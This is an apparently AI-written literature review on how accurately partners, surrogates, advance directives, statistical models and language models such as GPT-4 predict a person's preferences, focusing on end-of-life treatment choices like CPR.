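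Partners rating dishes and films gave the same rating only 34.5 percent of the time, compared with 30.5 percent for opposite-sex pairs in the same age group who weren't couples. Partners would therefore have predicted each other's ratings poorly if they had simply assumed they shared the same tastes. The table shows that they did better than that, by almost eight points among the young and about two among the old, so they knew something about each other beyond their own tastes.

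Participants still projected their own ratings onto their partners too much. On items where the two partners' ratings differed, older participants' predictions matched their own rating 48 percent of the time and their partner's actual rating 26 percent of the time, about the same as random guessing. For younger participants, the figures were 37 and 34 percent. Surrogates in the treatment studies made the same mistake.

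Kenny and Acitelli (2001), in *Accuracy and bias in the perception of the partner*, studied 238 dating and married couples and likewise concluded that assuming similarity is a bias that can sometimes make people accurate. How much people project may also depend on the question. Gere and LaBuda (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Accuracy and Bias in Romantic Partner Perceptions*, found that people projected more in judgments about a particular day and tracked their partner better in overall judgments. This suggests that guesses about whether a partner would mind something today may be less reliable than overall judgments of the partner.

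### Confidence and accuracy

Participants in the dishes-and-films experiment thought they were right about 62 percent of the time, which was about 20 points too high for the young couples and 25 for the old. Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, studied where such confidence comes from. In each of 57 student-age couples, who had been dating for a year and a half on average, one partner predicted how the other would answer questionnaires about sexual history, self-esteem, abilities and 37 everyday activities, such as cleaning their room or going to a bar.

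On the activities, they predicted the exact answer 29 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent by chance. Asked afterwards how many they had got right, they guessed about 22 of the 37, or 59 percent. The confidence ratings they gave as they went along averaged 80 percent. People seem to be less overconfident when they estimate how many answers they got right.

Swann and Gill also ran a comparison that most of this research lacks. They matched each set of predictions with the answers of somebody else's partner, which shows how accurate predictions would be if they relied only on a general idea of what students are like. On activities, the correlation was 0.57 for real couples and 0.28 for the shuffled ones. On sexual history it was 0.51 against 0.24, but on self-esteem the gap was smaller, at 0.59 against 0.49. This is some of the clearest evidence that knowing someone personally helps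 people predict their answers better than a stranger could, at least on taste and biography.

On three of the four questionnaires, more confident partners were hardly more accurate than less confident ones, with correlations between confidence and accuracy of −0.09 to 0.17. The exception was self-esteem, where the correlation was 0.53. People who were more involved in the relationship were more confident on every questionnaire, but their predictions did not match the pattern of their partner's answers any better.

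Longer-established couples might be more confident because couples who feel they don't know each other break up. So Swann and Gill followed 40 students from the start of term, when they had just met their roommates. Over six weeks, average confidence rose from 63 to 70 percent. Accuracy, measured as a correlation and averaged over four questionnaires, rose from about 0.42 to 0.47, a change small enough to be due to chance. But with only 40 people, the study could easily have missed a real improvement, so it is better evidence that confidence reliably grows with acquaintance than that accuracy doesn't.

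The researchers suggest that people become more confident in their judgments of someone as their picture of that person gets richer, whether or not the details bear on the question. If you know that your boyfriend gives to charity and goes to church, you may feel surer that he has had few sexual partners, though neither fact is good evidence of it. A third study looked at 55 people in dating relationships. Those in longer or more involved relationships wrote fuller descriptions of their partners and answered questions about them faster, and people with richer pictures of their partners were more confident.

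This is a problem for Rohin Shah's remark, because the ease he describes may come from knowing a lot about someone in general. But Swann and Gill compared confident people with unconfident people, while deciding when to ask depends on whether the same person is right more often when she feels sure. They also cite earlier research on predicting specific behaviour, in which confidence did correlate with accuracy, though only modestly.

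*Do You Know Me?* (Gershoff and Johar, 2006) found that people also overestimate how well their friends know their taste in films, and more so for close friends. The couples who rated dishes and films expected their partners to predict 64 percent of their ratings. Someone who asks a close friend to choose for them may be trusting the friend too much, and the friend is unlikely to warn them.

### Degrees of acquaintance

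Time had a weak effect in these studies, but a friend can still be a better judge than a stranger. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, combined 263 samples in which observers had rated the personalities of 44,178 people. Seeing someone more often improved the ratings somewhat, but accuracy rose substantially only when the observer was close to the person. A friend you see once a month may therefore know more about you than a colleague who has sat at the next desk for ten years. Closeness helped most with traits that are hard to see from outside, such as emotional stability.

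Thomas and Fletcher (2003), in *Mind-reading accuracy in intimate relationships*, tested how well partners, friends and strangers could infer what members of 50 dating couples had been thinking during a filmed conversation. Those closer to the person did better. Taken with the studies of couples, this suggests that people learn most of what they will ever learn about someone fairly early, so researchers who compare two years together with forty should find little difference.

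Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, compared how accurately a computer model and people in different relationships judge someone's personality. They gave a 100-item personality questionnaire to 86,220 Facebook users and trained a simple statistical model to predict the results from the pages each user had "liked". Some users' Facebook friends also rated them on a ten-item questionnaire. The model's judgments had a correlation of 0.56 with the users' self-ratings, compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgments. The model matched the accuracy of a work colleague with about 10 likes, a friend with 70, a family member with 150 and a spouse with 300.

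That result made headlines as a victory of computers over people, but it is now mainly of historical interest because the model was a linear regression, far cruder than current AI systems. The comparison was also uneven, since the model had learned from thousands of completed questionnaires how people with given tastes describe themselves, while the friends gave their opinion on a much shorter form. The ranking of the humans is more useful here, because spouses again did much better than colleagues. But predicting a personality score is very different from predicting a choice. Knowing that your brother is conscientious, for example, won't tell you whether he would mind your borrowing his bicycle.

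### Imagining and asking

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on the common advice to imagine another person's perspective when unsure what they would want. Some participants predicted their spouse's attitudes or preferred activities, while others read emotions from faces or judged whether someone was lying. Most people expected that imagining the other's perspective would help. It made their guesses less self-centred but no more accurate, and overall it may have made them slightly worse. In the last experiment, people who could talk to the other person first predicted better.

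The result makes sense because Ben can learn where Anna differs from him by asking her. If he only imagines her point of view, he becomes more likely to depart from his own answers without learning where hers differ.

Lerouge and Warlop (2006), in *Why It Is So Hard to Predict Our Partner's Product Preferences*, asked people who had been with their partners for more than two years on average to predict a partner's or a stranger's tastes in bedroom furniture. When participants received feedback on what the other person actually liked, familiarity could make their predictions worse. Lerouge and Warlop found that people predicting for their partner took in the feedback and even projected their own tastes less, but then ignored it and relied on their existing beliefs about their partner, which were less informative.

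You can ask a sister what she prefers, which you can't do with a written rule, but this helps only if you actually ask her and believe her answer. The question also needs to be about the case at hand, because an earlier answer may no longer hold. When people rated dishes, films and kitchens again after six to eight weeks, they gave the same rating to only about half of them.

### Predicting objections

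This evidence doesn't quite test whether people can tell what someone they know would object to. An objection is usually a strong negative reaction to something a particular person has done, unlike a preference such as liking omelettes.

A partner ought to know about unusual strong dislikes that a stranger would miss, but the German food data are mixed on how well partners predict them. Couples predicted strong preferences better than mild ones, likes better than dislikes, and common tastes better than unusual ones. Sliced apples were the most popular food, with an average rating of 5.8 out of 7. If one partner in a couple together for 29 years rates apples at 6 and the other rates them at 7, the study's published model gives an expected error of about 0.5 points in the first partner's prediction. If the other rates them at 1, the expected error is about 2.1, so the average prediction would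 be about 3. The first partner would tend to know that the other doesn't like apples but underestimate how much they dislike them. This is a rough calculation from a model of averages.

Friesen and Kammrath's *What It Pays to Know About a Close Other* (2011) came closer to measuring how well friends predict each other's objections. The researchers wrote 72 descriptions of behaviour that might bother someone. Each friend in a pair rated how much every behaviour upset them and how much they thought it upset the other. Predictions correlated with the friend's own ratings at 0.27 on average, the same as Davis and colleagues found for spouses' predictions about new products. Friends who knew more about what upset each other reported less conflict.

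Stanton (2015), in *Perceiving Behaviors That "Push a Partner's Buttons"*, adapted the list for 80 couples and asked each person how much a behaviour bothers their partner when they do it themselves, rather than in general. The 24 behaviours included dishonesty, clinginess and stubbornness. Partners picked up the pattern of each other's answers, and on average they neither overestimated nor underestimated how bothered the other was. But their own feelings influenced their predictions more. Predictions rose by 0.12 to 0.23 points when a behaviour bothered the partner one point more on the five-point scale, and by 0.27 to 0.38 points when it bothered the predictor one point more.

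Even the first of those figures may overstate how much knowing the person helps. Nearly everyone minds being lied to more than having a partner who jokes too much, so a stranger could have predicted part of the pattern. Stanton's analysis accounts for the predictor's own feelings, but not for what bothers people in general.

People also tracked a partner's answers less well if the partner was anxious about being abandoned or uncomfortable with closeness. They may know when a partner has these insecurities, since *Are we actually any good at guessing our partner's attachment style?* (Dolan, 2026) reports new research in which people detected them fairly accurately, though with some bias.

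People who know what bothers a friend don't necessarily treat that friend differently. In a second study of pairs of friends, *What Pushes Your Buttons?* (Friesen, 2010) asked whether people adjusted their behaviour to avoid upsetting each other, and almost none reported doing so.

In these studies, participants answer questions about broad types of behaviour. A direct test would give one partner a list of particular acts, such as breaking a promise to be home by seven or spending $400 on a guitar, mixed with acts nobody minds. That partner would then pick out the ones the other would object to. Researchers have hardly measured this ability, although it is much closer to Shah's claim than predicting a partner's taste in kitchens is.

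People would probably do better on such a test. Swann and Gill point out that their participants had to predict behavior in all sorts of settings, while in daily life people mostly need to predict how someone will behave toward them, which may be much easier. Gill and Swann (2004) supported this idea in *On What It Means to Know Someone*, finding that people were more accurate about what mattered to their own relationship with a person. A husband sees his wife's reaction every time he comes home late, and she has reason to make it clear. He gets no such feedback about her wishes on resuscitation, and little about whether she would like films they haven't watched together.

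## Trials of written instructions from the patient

An advance directive is a document in which a person states treatment wishes, such as whether to be resuscitated, or names a surrogate, in case they later cannot decide. It is a written rule that covers only the person who wrote it, and the people who apply it often know that person well. If they predict the person's choices better with the directive than without it, written instructions add something to personal familiarity. In most trials that tested this, relatives predicted no better with the directive.

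### Checklists, value statements and powers of attorney

A living will is a directive that contains instructions about treatment, often as a checklist. *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* (Martins, Sousa and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the official Portuguese form. Patients first choose which of three situations their instructions apply to: a terminal disease, no expected recovery, or unconsciousness from an irreversible brain or psychiatric disease with failing lungs, kidneys or heart. They then answer yes or no to twelve statements, which include refusing cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), refusing blood transfusions, and wanting a particular person there when life support ends.

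Other directives record what matters to the patient and leave the treatments open. In *The Values History*, Doukas and McCullough (1991) recommended supplementing the living will with such a document. A patient might write that she cares more about recognizing her family than about living longer, and her doctors would have to work out whether that means giving her antibiotics. In legal terms, the checklist is closer to a rule and the value statement to a standard.

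A durable power of attorney for health care names a surrogate and need not contain instructions. A patient who signs only this document relies on the surrogate's judgment and knowledge of her.

### What relatives gained from a directive

Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or older and the surrogates they had chosen, mostly spouses (62 percent) and children (29 percent). The surrogates predicted whether the patient would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in each of nine illness scenarios.

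The researchers randomly assigned the pairs to five groups. In the control group, surrogates made their predictions without a directive. In the other four, they first read either a directive about specific scenarios or a value statement that the patient had completed. For each type of directive, surrogates in one of the two groups also discussed it with the patient.

Neither type of written instruction significantly improved surrogates' accuracy for any scenario or treatment, with or without discussion. According to Shalowitz and colleagues' 2006 review, surrogates in this trial were right 71 percent of the time with discussion and 74 percent without it. With about 80 pairs in each group, the trial could have missed an improvement of a few points, but probably not a large one.

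This is surprising, because the surrogates had the directive in front of them and didn't have to find it or remember what was in it. They may have trusted what they already believed about the patient more than the directive, much as Lerouge and Warlop's participants ignored feedback about their partner's taste in furniture. The patients' inconsistency would also have limited any gain, because a surrogate who follows the directive gets a question wrong if the patient answers it differently in the interview.

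A smaller experiment, with 60 older women and their proxies, tested discussion alone. Some pairs first talked about the woman's values, and then all the proxies made decisions for the women in ten situations at each of three levels of mental functioning. Pairs who had talked agreed significantly more often in only 3 of the 30 cases, and their percentage agreement was higher in only 11. Overall, the proxies were right 58 percent of the time after a discussion and 64 percent without one. With such small groups, that gap could easily be chance, but it is no evidence that talking helped.

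A later trial with 235 older adults combined discussion and writing. Its protocol, *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, describes cases set in four states of health, from the person's current health to severe dementia. By the end, 80 percent of the experimental group had written down their wishes. But according to *Promoting advance care planning among community-based older adults*, their proxies' accuracy improved no more than the control group's, except among pairs who had disagreed most at the start. That exception is plausible because those proxies had the most to learn, but it may be luck, since the benefit appeared in only one subgroup.

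The participants in this trial nevertheless became more confident that the surrogate's future decisions would match the older adult's wishes (Bravo, Sene and colleagues, 2018, *Effects of advance care planning on confidence in surrogates' ability*). By the end of the program, the odds of greater confidence rose about threefold among the older adults and almost sixfold among the surrogates. Over the next six months, the surrogates lost some of their confidence but the older adults did not. Bravo and colleagues recommend warning people that their confidence may rise even if the surrogate predicts no better. Discussion also made pairs in Ditto and colleagues' trial feel better understood and more comfortable if the patient had not previously written a directive.

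Martins and colleagues' trial, with 58 pairs of patients and caregivers in a Portuguese palliative care service, was more encouraging. Patients filled in the official form, and caregivers separately filled it in as they thought the patient would want. A doctor then went through the patient's answers with half the pairs, and talked with the other half about symptoms for the same length of time. A month later the caregivers completed the form again.

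Averaged from the published figures for the twelve statements, agreement rose from about 70 to 77 percent after the discussion and fell from 72 to 69 percent in the control group. The differences were not statistically significant, and with 29 pairs in each group, a single pair changes the agreement on any statement by more than three percentage points. Although the caregivers in the discussion group had heard the patients' answers, 5 of the 29 still gave a different answer from the patient's on CPR a month later, compared with 8 before the discussion.

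### Doctors who had never met the patient

A directive might be more useful to a stranger. Coppola and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy of primary care and hospital-based physicians' predictions* (2001). They asked 24 primary care doctors to predict the wishes of 82 of their own older patients, and 17 emergency and critical care doctors who had never dealt with those patients to do the same. The questions again covered four treatments in nine scenarios. Doctors made predictions with no directive, with the patient's value statement or with the patient's scenario-based directive.

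Relatives were more accurate than the doctors, and hospital doctors without a directive were the least accurate. Neither type of directive helped the primary care doctors, who knew the patients. The scenario-based directive made the hospital doctors, who didn't know the patients, more accurate and more confident in some of the scenarios.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a significant gain in one group and no significant gain in the other does not show that the groups differ, and both groups had few doctors. Reading a few directives may also have taught the hospital doctors about older patients in general, as interviews probably did for the doctors in Akron. Researchers could check this by giving some doctors a directive written by a different patient, much as Swann and Gill matched predictions with somebody else's partner.

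The pattern is still what one would expect if a written directive and familiarity with the patient supply much of the same information. A daughter already knows, or thinks she knows, some of what is in her father's directive, while the doctor on duty knows none of it. This matters in practice because, as Coppola and colleagues point out, emergency and critical care specialists are the doctors most often involved in deciding whether to start life support.

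### Conversations about expected complications

Guided conversations have had much better results among patients who already have a serious disease. Between 2004 and 2007, researchers in three Wisconsin cities studied 313 patients with chronic heart failure or kidney disease and their surrogates. In the experimental group, trained health professionals interviewed patients about four situations they could expect their disease to bring. The interviews produced a document for each patient stating their goals for care in each situation and how much latitude the surrogate should have.

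When researchers asked surrogates about those goals, kappa was between 0.61 and 0.78 in the interview group and between 0.07 and 0.28 in the control group. If the patients had chosen between two equally popular answers, those kappas would mean that surrogates were right about 80 to 89 percent of the time with the interview and 54 to 64 percent without it.

Why did this work when Ditto and colleagues' directives didn't? The table shows that the trials tested different things.

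| Trial | What patients wrote about or discussed | What surrogates had to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditto and colleagues | Illness scenarios or general values | Four treatments in nine scenarios | No significant gain |
| Wisconsin interviews | Goals in four expected complications | Goals in the same four complications | Kappa 0.61–0.78, against 0.07–0.28 |
| Martins and colleagues | Twelve statements on a form | The same twelve statements, a month later | About 77% agreement, against 69%; not significant |

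The Wisconsin surrogates answered questions about the same situations the interviews had covered. Their high scores show that surrogates can learn a patient's goals in those situations, but not that they can apply this knowledge to a new one. Ditto and colleagues asked surrogates about a long series of specific treatment choices, which is closer to testing whether they could apply what they had read.

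The overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the Portuguese caregivers also answered the questions they had discussed and improved much less. One difference is that the Portuguese patients filled in their forms before talking to the doctor, and the researchers scored caregivers against those first answers. A caregiver who noticed that the conversation had changed the patient's mind would have been marked wrong. The Wisconsin interviews also aimed to help patients make informed choices, so some of the improvement may have come from patients forming clearer goals, which are easier for anyone to predict.

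The interviews were useful even though they told surrogates the answers. If doctors can foresee the main complications of a disease, the family needs to know what the patient wants in each. A more recent trial, *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis*, had similar success with 426 patients and their surrogates. Pairs guided through planning by dialysis center staff agreed more often on goals for end-of-life care than pairs receiving usual care, and the patients felt less conflicted about their decisions.

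### Why directives fail

Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, argue that living wills have failed and that governments and hospitals should stop promoting them to everyone. For a living will to work, they say, people have to write one, know what they will want and express it clearly. The document then has to reach whoever makes the decision, and that person has to understand and follow it. They found serious problems at each of these steps.

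Only about 18 percent of Americans had a living will. In one study of dialysis patients, all thought living wills were a good idea, but only 35 percent had one.

People who do write a directive may not understand what they are refusing. Fagerlin and Schneider report that people greatly overestimate how well CPR works and hardly know what it is. The description of a treatment also affects patients' choices. In one study they cite, 201 older people considered the same case with the intervention described in different ways. Twelve percent chose it when the description was negative, 18 percent when the wording came from a directive already in use, and 30 percent when the description was positive. More than three-quarters changed their minds at least once.

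Better explanations may help with this. In *Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital*, most patients who received help with planning used decision aids to decide about specific treatments such as resuscitation and tube feeding. These wishes were consistent with their general goals.

Even patients who know what they want have trouble putting it in writing. Fagerlin and Schneider compare the task to drafting a statute. A legislator has to decide exactly what rule she wants, imagine all the circumstances where it might apply, and find words that cover only those circumstances. Nobody can do this completely, so statutes leave officials some discretion and courts have to interpret them. Doctors and surrogates have neither the training nor the institutions to interpret a living will in the same way. He et al. noticed a similar lack of interpretive help for the written principles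 used in AI training.

Fagerlin and Schneider argue that ordinary wills work well enough because they have advantages that a patient's written instructions lack. Most people have little property and few plausible heirs, and lawyers have spent centuries standardizing the wording. If a will is still unclear, courts ignore the person's wishes and apply a default rule.

Drafters of living wills have tried both general and specific wording. The first forms were too general to settle much. Later forms were elaborate questionnaires that asked about more situations than patients could understand. Values histories then returned to general statements, so somebody again had to infer an answer about a particular treatment. The Portuguese checklist shows that specific wording can be confusing too. It has one statement agreeing to take part in experimental studies and another refusing to, and caregivers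 matched patients on these two statements only 48 and 55 percent of the time, even after the discussion.

Some words in directives look precise but are hard to apply at the bedside. Patients often use directives to forgo treatment if their condition is "terminal" or "irreversible", but doctors and surrogates often can't tell when a patient has reached that point, as Sudore and Fried note in *Redefining the “Planning” in Advance Care Planning* (2010). Fagerlin and Schneider cite a finding that on the day before death, the median heart failure patient still had a 50 percent chance of living another six months. Families and doctors therefore tend to try treatment first and consult the directive only when the patient is obviously dying, by which time treatment looks pointless anyway.

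Patients also can't foresee everything. Sudore and Fried describe a patient with lung cancer who has refused a breathing machine and then develops acute heart failure, which a short time on the machine could successfully treat. The wording of the refusal covers this case, but the patient may have been thinking only of a slow death from cancer. A relative who knows why the patient refused could help the doctors decide whether to follow the refusal, even if the same relative would do badly on a questionnaire.

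Many directives never reach the clinicians treating the patient. In a study of 182 patients who had completed a living will before admission, only 26 percent of the charts recorded it accurately and 16 percent contained the form. In another study, 35 percent of nursing home patients with a living will had it with them when transferred to the hospital. Fagerlin and Schneider consider this the easiest of the problems to fix, but they doubt that fixing it would be worth the cost.

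People who have read a directive may not follow it. In *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia*, Nicholas and colleagues (2024) asked respondents to a national survey what a surrogate should choose for a hospitalized older adult. Respondents leaned toward comfort care for patients with dementia, even when the directive called for life-extending treatment, and toward life-extending treatment for patients without dementia, even when the directive called for comfort care.

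The participants' own wishes strongly affected their recommendations. According to Vasquez's summary of the research, *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients*, only 11 percent of people who would want comfort care for themselves recommended extending the life of a patient with dementia, compared with 51 percent of those who would want their own lives extended despite disability. For patients without dementia, the figures were 49 and 92 percent. People continue to favor their own preferences when they have the patient's in writing, so projection is evidently not just a way of filling in missing information. However, these participants were judging an imaginary stranger, and a daughter might take her father's written wishes more seriously.

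Fagerlin and Schneider make a strong case against asking every healthy adult to sign a living will. But they go beyond the evidence when they claim that no amount of tinkering could make living wills effective as public policy. They relied on a single trial, by Ditto and colleagues, to judge whether living wills help relatives predict what patients want. They also make an exception for patients whose medical situation is plain, whose crisis is near, and whose preferences are strong and specific. Many heart and kidney patients come close to that description, and the interviews that worked best were with patients like them.

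### Preparing surrogates instead of binding them

Fagerlin and Schneider recommend a durable power of attorney for most people who want to control their future treatment. Choosing a person is simpler and more familiar than choosing treatments for unknown illnesses, and the surrogate will know more when the decision comes than the patient could have known in advance. But the document doesn't make the surrogate a better judge of what the patient wants, and relatives without instructions get this wrong about a third of the time.

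To address this, Sudore and Fried suggest preparing patients and surrogates to make decisions with doctors when the need arises, and treating any directive as one piece of information among several. A doctor would first help the patient choose a surrogate. Over the years, the doctor would use illnesses the patient has had or seen in others to ask what she hopes for and fears, and would check whether her views have changed. The patient would also decide how far the surrogate may depart from her earlier wishes.

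One of their suggested questions is whether there are decisions the patient would never want her surrogate to change. Her answer sets a few firm rules and leaves everything else to the surrogate's judgment. A patient who has long objected to a particular treatment can still rule it out without predicting her wishes about every other treatment.

Many patients seem to want this freedom for their families. In two large American studies that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, 71 and 78 percent of patients preferred to leave final decisions about resuscitation to their family and doctor instead of having their own preferences followed. A surrogate who departed from what one of these patients had said earlier might be doing what the patient asked, but a study that scored her choice against the patient's questionnaire would count it as a mistake. The Wisconsin researchers avoided part of this problem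 by also measuring whether surrogates knew how much latitude they had, and the interviews improved that knowledge too.

There is less evidence that preparation leads to better decisions. Sudore and Fried left that question to future research. In the dialysis trial, surrogates in the planning group had less anxiety than the control group after the patient's death, but about as much depression and post-traumatic distress.

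Surrogates with more freedom also have more room to follow their own preferences. Nicholas and colleagues suggest that patients choose a surrogate whose preferences are close to their own, so that projection would usually lead to the right choice.

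## Statistical and AI predictors tested against relatives

When a patient has left no instructions, a doctor can ask the family or look at what similar people choose. A patient preference predictor is a statistical or AI model that uses data on such choices to estimate which treatment a patient would want. The simplest predictors use no personal information about the patient and apply no written norm. They are a useful baseline for judging relatives' predictions, because if forty years of marriage help a wife predict her husband's choices, she should do better than a predictor based only on what strangers want.

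### Predicting what most people choose

*Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices* (Smucker, Houts and colleagues, 2000) found that predicting the most common treatment choice for every patient was as accurate as asking the surrogates. The study apparently used the same 401 older outpatients and surrogates as Ditto and colleagues' trial of advance directives.

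Majority opinion can shift, which might leave old survey answers out of date. In *Predicting Elderly Outpatients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002) questioned healthy older outpatients three times over two years about scenarios ranging from their current health to Alzheimer's disease, terminal cancer and coma. During that time, the majority came to refuse treatment in more of the scenarios. Both the original majority answers and an updated set still predicted patients' choices better than the surrogates did. The surrogates made their predictions at the same time as the patients answered, so they could have noticed if a patient's views had changed.

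The majority guess works only if researchers have already asked many people about the same situation. Shalowitz and colleagues instead wrote a general rule, using published surveys of Americans. In one survey, 75 percent of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Other research suggested that many people would want life-saving treatment for even a 1 percent chance of an outcome they found acceptable. The rule therefore predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterward, and would refuse it otherwise.

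On scenarios from earlier studies of surrogates, the rule and the surrogates were each right just over 78 percent of the time. Many scenarios gave no numerical chance of recovery, so the researchers had the rule predict refusal when the wording was pessimistic and acceptance when it was optimistic. They already had the patients' answers when they made these choices, which could have favored the rule slightly.

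The scenarios were also easier than average. Surrogates are right about 68 percent of the time across all the studies, ten percentage points lower than in this test. Shalowitz and colleagues think this is because many of the scenarios they could use involved the patient's current health or familiar subjects such as coma and CPR. The rule and the surrogates would probably both be less accurate on harder questions, but this test can't show which would do worse.

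The researchers expected a predictor to improve with data on how preferences vary between groups. They imagined a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If 90 percent of similar men would refuse antibiotics, his doctor would have strong evidence that he would refuse too. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler have since advocated this kind of predictor.

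### When a relative disagrees with the prediction

Shalowitz and colleagues suggested three uses for a predictor. It could inform the surrogate's decision, it could replace the surrogate, or people could choose between the two in an advance directive. If it only informs the surrogate, someone has to decide how much weight to give its prediction when the surrogate disagrees.

Suppose that 90 percent of similar patients would refuse antibiotics, but the man's daughter thinks he would accept them. Suppose also that daughters are right 68 percent of the time, both about fathers who would accept and about fathers who would refuse. Out of 1,000 such fathers, 100 would accept, and the daughters of 68 of them would say so. The other 900 would refuse, but 288 of their daughters would wrongly predict acceptance. The chance that a daughter who predicts acceptance is right is therefore

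68 / (68 + 288) ≈ 19 percent.

If only 60 percent of similar patients would refuse, the same daughter would be right 59 percent of the time when she predicted acceptance. On these assumptions, a doctor who wants the most likely answer should follow her only when the majority among similar patients is smaller than 68 percent.

But 68 percent is an average, and some relatives know much more than others. A daughter who heard her father ask for antibiotics in a similar situation last winter has better evidence than one who is guessing from his character. A doctor can find out which is the case by asking the daughter what her prediction is based on. Asking how sure she is would help less, since confidence is only a weak guide to accuracy.

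### Machine learning on a Swiss survey

Starke and colleagues (*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, 2025) built what they describe as the first machine-learning patient preference predictor. They used answers from 1,811 people in the Swiss part of a European survey of older adults, the same survey that Meier and colleagues used to study couples. The models predicted whether a person would want CPR if their heart or breathing stopped.

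Starke and colleagues trained three models on increasingly personal data. The first used demographic facts, the second used information a hospital would probably have in its electronic records, and the third used richer information about what the person wanted. They trained each model on four-fifths of the people and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on everyone. All three models predicted people's wishes better than their partners did, and the best accuracy was 70.6 percent.

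That is only slightly better than always guessing the majority answer. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) found that 65.2 percent of people aged 58 and over in the same survey wanted resuscitation. Among the couples, the figure was 63.3 percent. Predicting "yes" for everyone would therefore have been right about 63 to 65 percent of the time.

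| Prediction of a person's wish about CPR | Correct |
|---|---|
| "Yes" for everyone | 63–65% |
| Partners, counting "I have no idea" as wrong | about 56% |
| Partners who gave a definite answer | about 67% |
| Best machine-learning model | 70.6% |

The two figures for partners are estimated from the averages that Meier and colleagues report for couples, assuming that people ticked "I have no idea" as often on this question as on the one about reduced awareness. They could be off by a few points. The machine-learning study used a larger sample, so small differences in the table mean little.

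The model's lead over partners depends heavily on how the "no idea" answers count. If the partners who gave that answer had said "yes" instead, partners overall would have been right about 67 percent of the time, only three or four points below the model.

Personal data probably didn't add much either. The demographic model could have scored 63 to 65 percent by predicting "yes" for everyone, so it probably did at least that well. If it did, adding health records and information about personal wishes improved accuracy by at most five to seven points. This is weak support for the idea that a predictor needs to know a lot about someone.

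A model trained on these answers will also reproduce any mistakes behind them. In Switzerland, fewer than 8 percent of 70-year-olds survive CPR performed outside a hospital, but only 9.3 percent of the people surveyed chose the correct range, 0 to 25 percent. Those who did were 18 points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after allowing for differences in health and background. The resuscitation question also didn't mention comfort care as an alternative, so some people may have thought refusing CPR meant being abandoned. A relative who knows the patient misunderstood CPR could take that into account, but a predictor trained on the survey would match its answers less accurately if it did so.

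### Tests of language models

Critics of the early predictors objected that a prediction based on other people's choices doesn't respect the patient's own values, however accurate it is. In response, the bioethicist Brian Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, wrote *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They proposed fine-tuning a large language model, or training it further, on material by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and interviews. They call this a personalized patient preference predictor, or P4.

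Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, report that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of the P4. They regard the Swiss models as an early version of the idea, built with somewhat different methods. Those models learned from survey answers, not from a patient's own writing, so they don't show how accurate a P4 would be.

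A language model's answer can change with the wording of the question, even with how polite it is. Earp and colleagues accept this problem but reply that wording sways people too. They want researchers to test different wordings systematically before anyone relies on the predictions.

*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old, on 50 synthetic patients with 48 choices each. The researchers generated these patients from real answers to a survey in which people with a history of cancer chose repeatedly between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost.

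GPT-4 predicted 20 of a patient's choices with 70.5 percent accuracy after seeing the other 28. When the researchers picked the 28 examples at random, its accuracy was 69.9 percent. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53 percent with 5 examples, barely better than a coin flip, to 64 percent with 10, then leveled off. GPT-4 did better when the difference between the two treatments was more obvious.

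Cheng and colleagues describe this accuracy as comparable to that of surrogates, but no surrogates answered these questions, and surrogates' accuracy depends heavily on the topic. A fair comparison would have surrogates and GPT-4 predict the same patients' choices.

The same team's follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, says earlier results of about 70 percent accuracy were based on patients with similar preferences. A model can predict such patients' choices well without learning anything about the individual. For the new test, the researchers simulated 605 kidney patients who differed in how much they valued a longer-lasting kidney or a shorter wait for a transplant. GPT-4 predicted one choice per patient. It was right 75.5 percent of the time after seeing one of the patient's other choices, 78.2 percent after three and 80.0 percent after five.

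A single choice between two kidneys reveals little about a person, so much of the 75.5 percent accuracy probably came from preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as for a kidney that works longer. The four extra examples raised accuracy by four or five points. GPT-4's average confidence was close to its accuracy, at 75.6 percent with one example and about 79 percent with three or five. The students Swann and Gill studied, by contrast, were far more confident than accurate. But matching averages don't show that GPT-4's confidence was lower for the predictions that were more likely to be wrong.

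Synthetic patients are useful for testing whether a model can work out someone's priorities from a few choices. In the kidney study, each one was a set of numerical weights with some random variation. They don't misunderstand the options, tell different people different things or change their minds after a bad night in hospital, as real patients can. A good predictor must be accurate with synthetic patients, but that accuracy doesn't show that it would work with real ones.

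### Whether personal data is worth using

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the personalized design fails regardless of what data the patient has left. If her messages contain evidence about the decision, her family and doctors should look at it directly. If the messages contain no such evidence, the model will still produce an answer from general patterns in its original training, and the family may mistake that answer for the patient's own view.

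Marchegiani imagines a woman, Alice, whom a car crash has left brain-damaged and unconscious. With life support she might survive, but she would be completely paralyzed. In one version, Alice had written to a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than living that way. A model fine-tuned on her messages would predict that she would refuse life support. But the message is better evidence, because her family can see that it was recent and part of a serious conversation. In another version, Alice never wrote about anything relevant, and the model would predict just as confidently that she wants to live.

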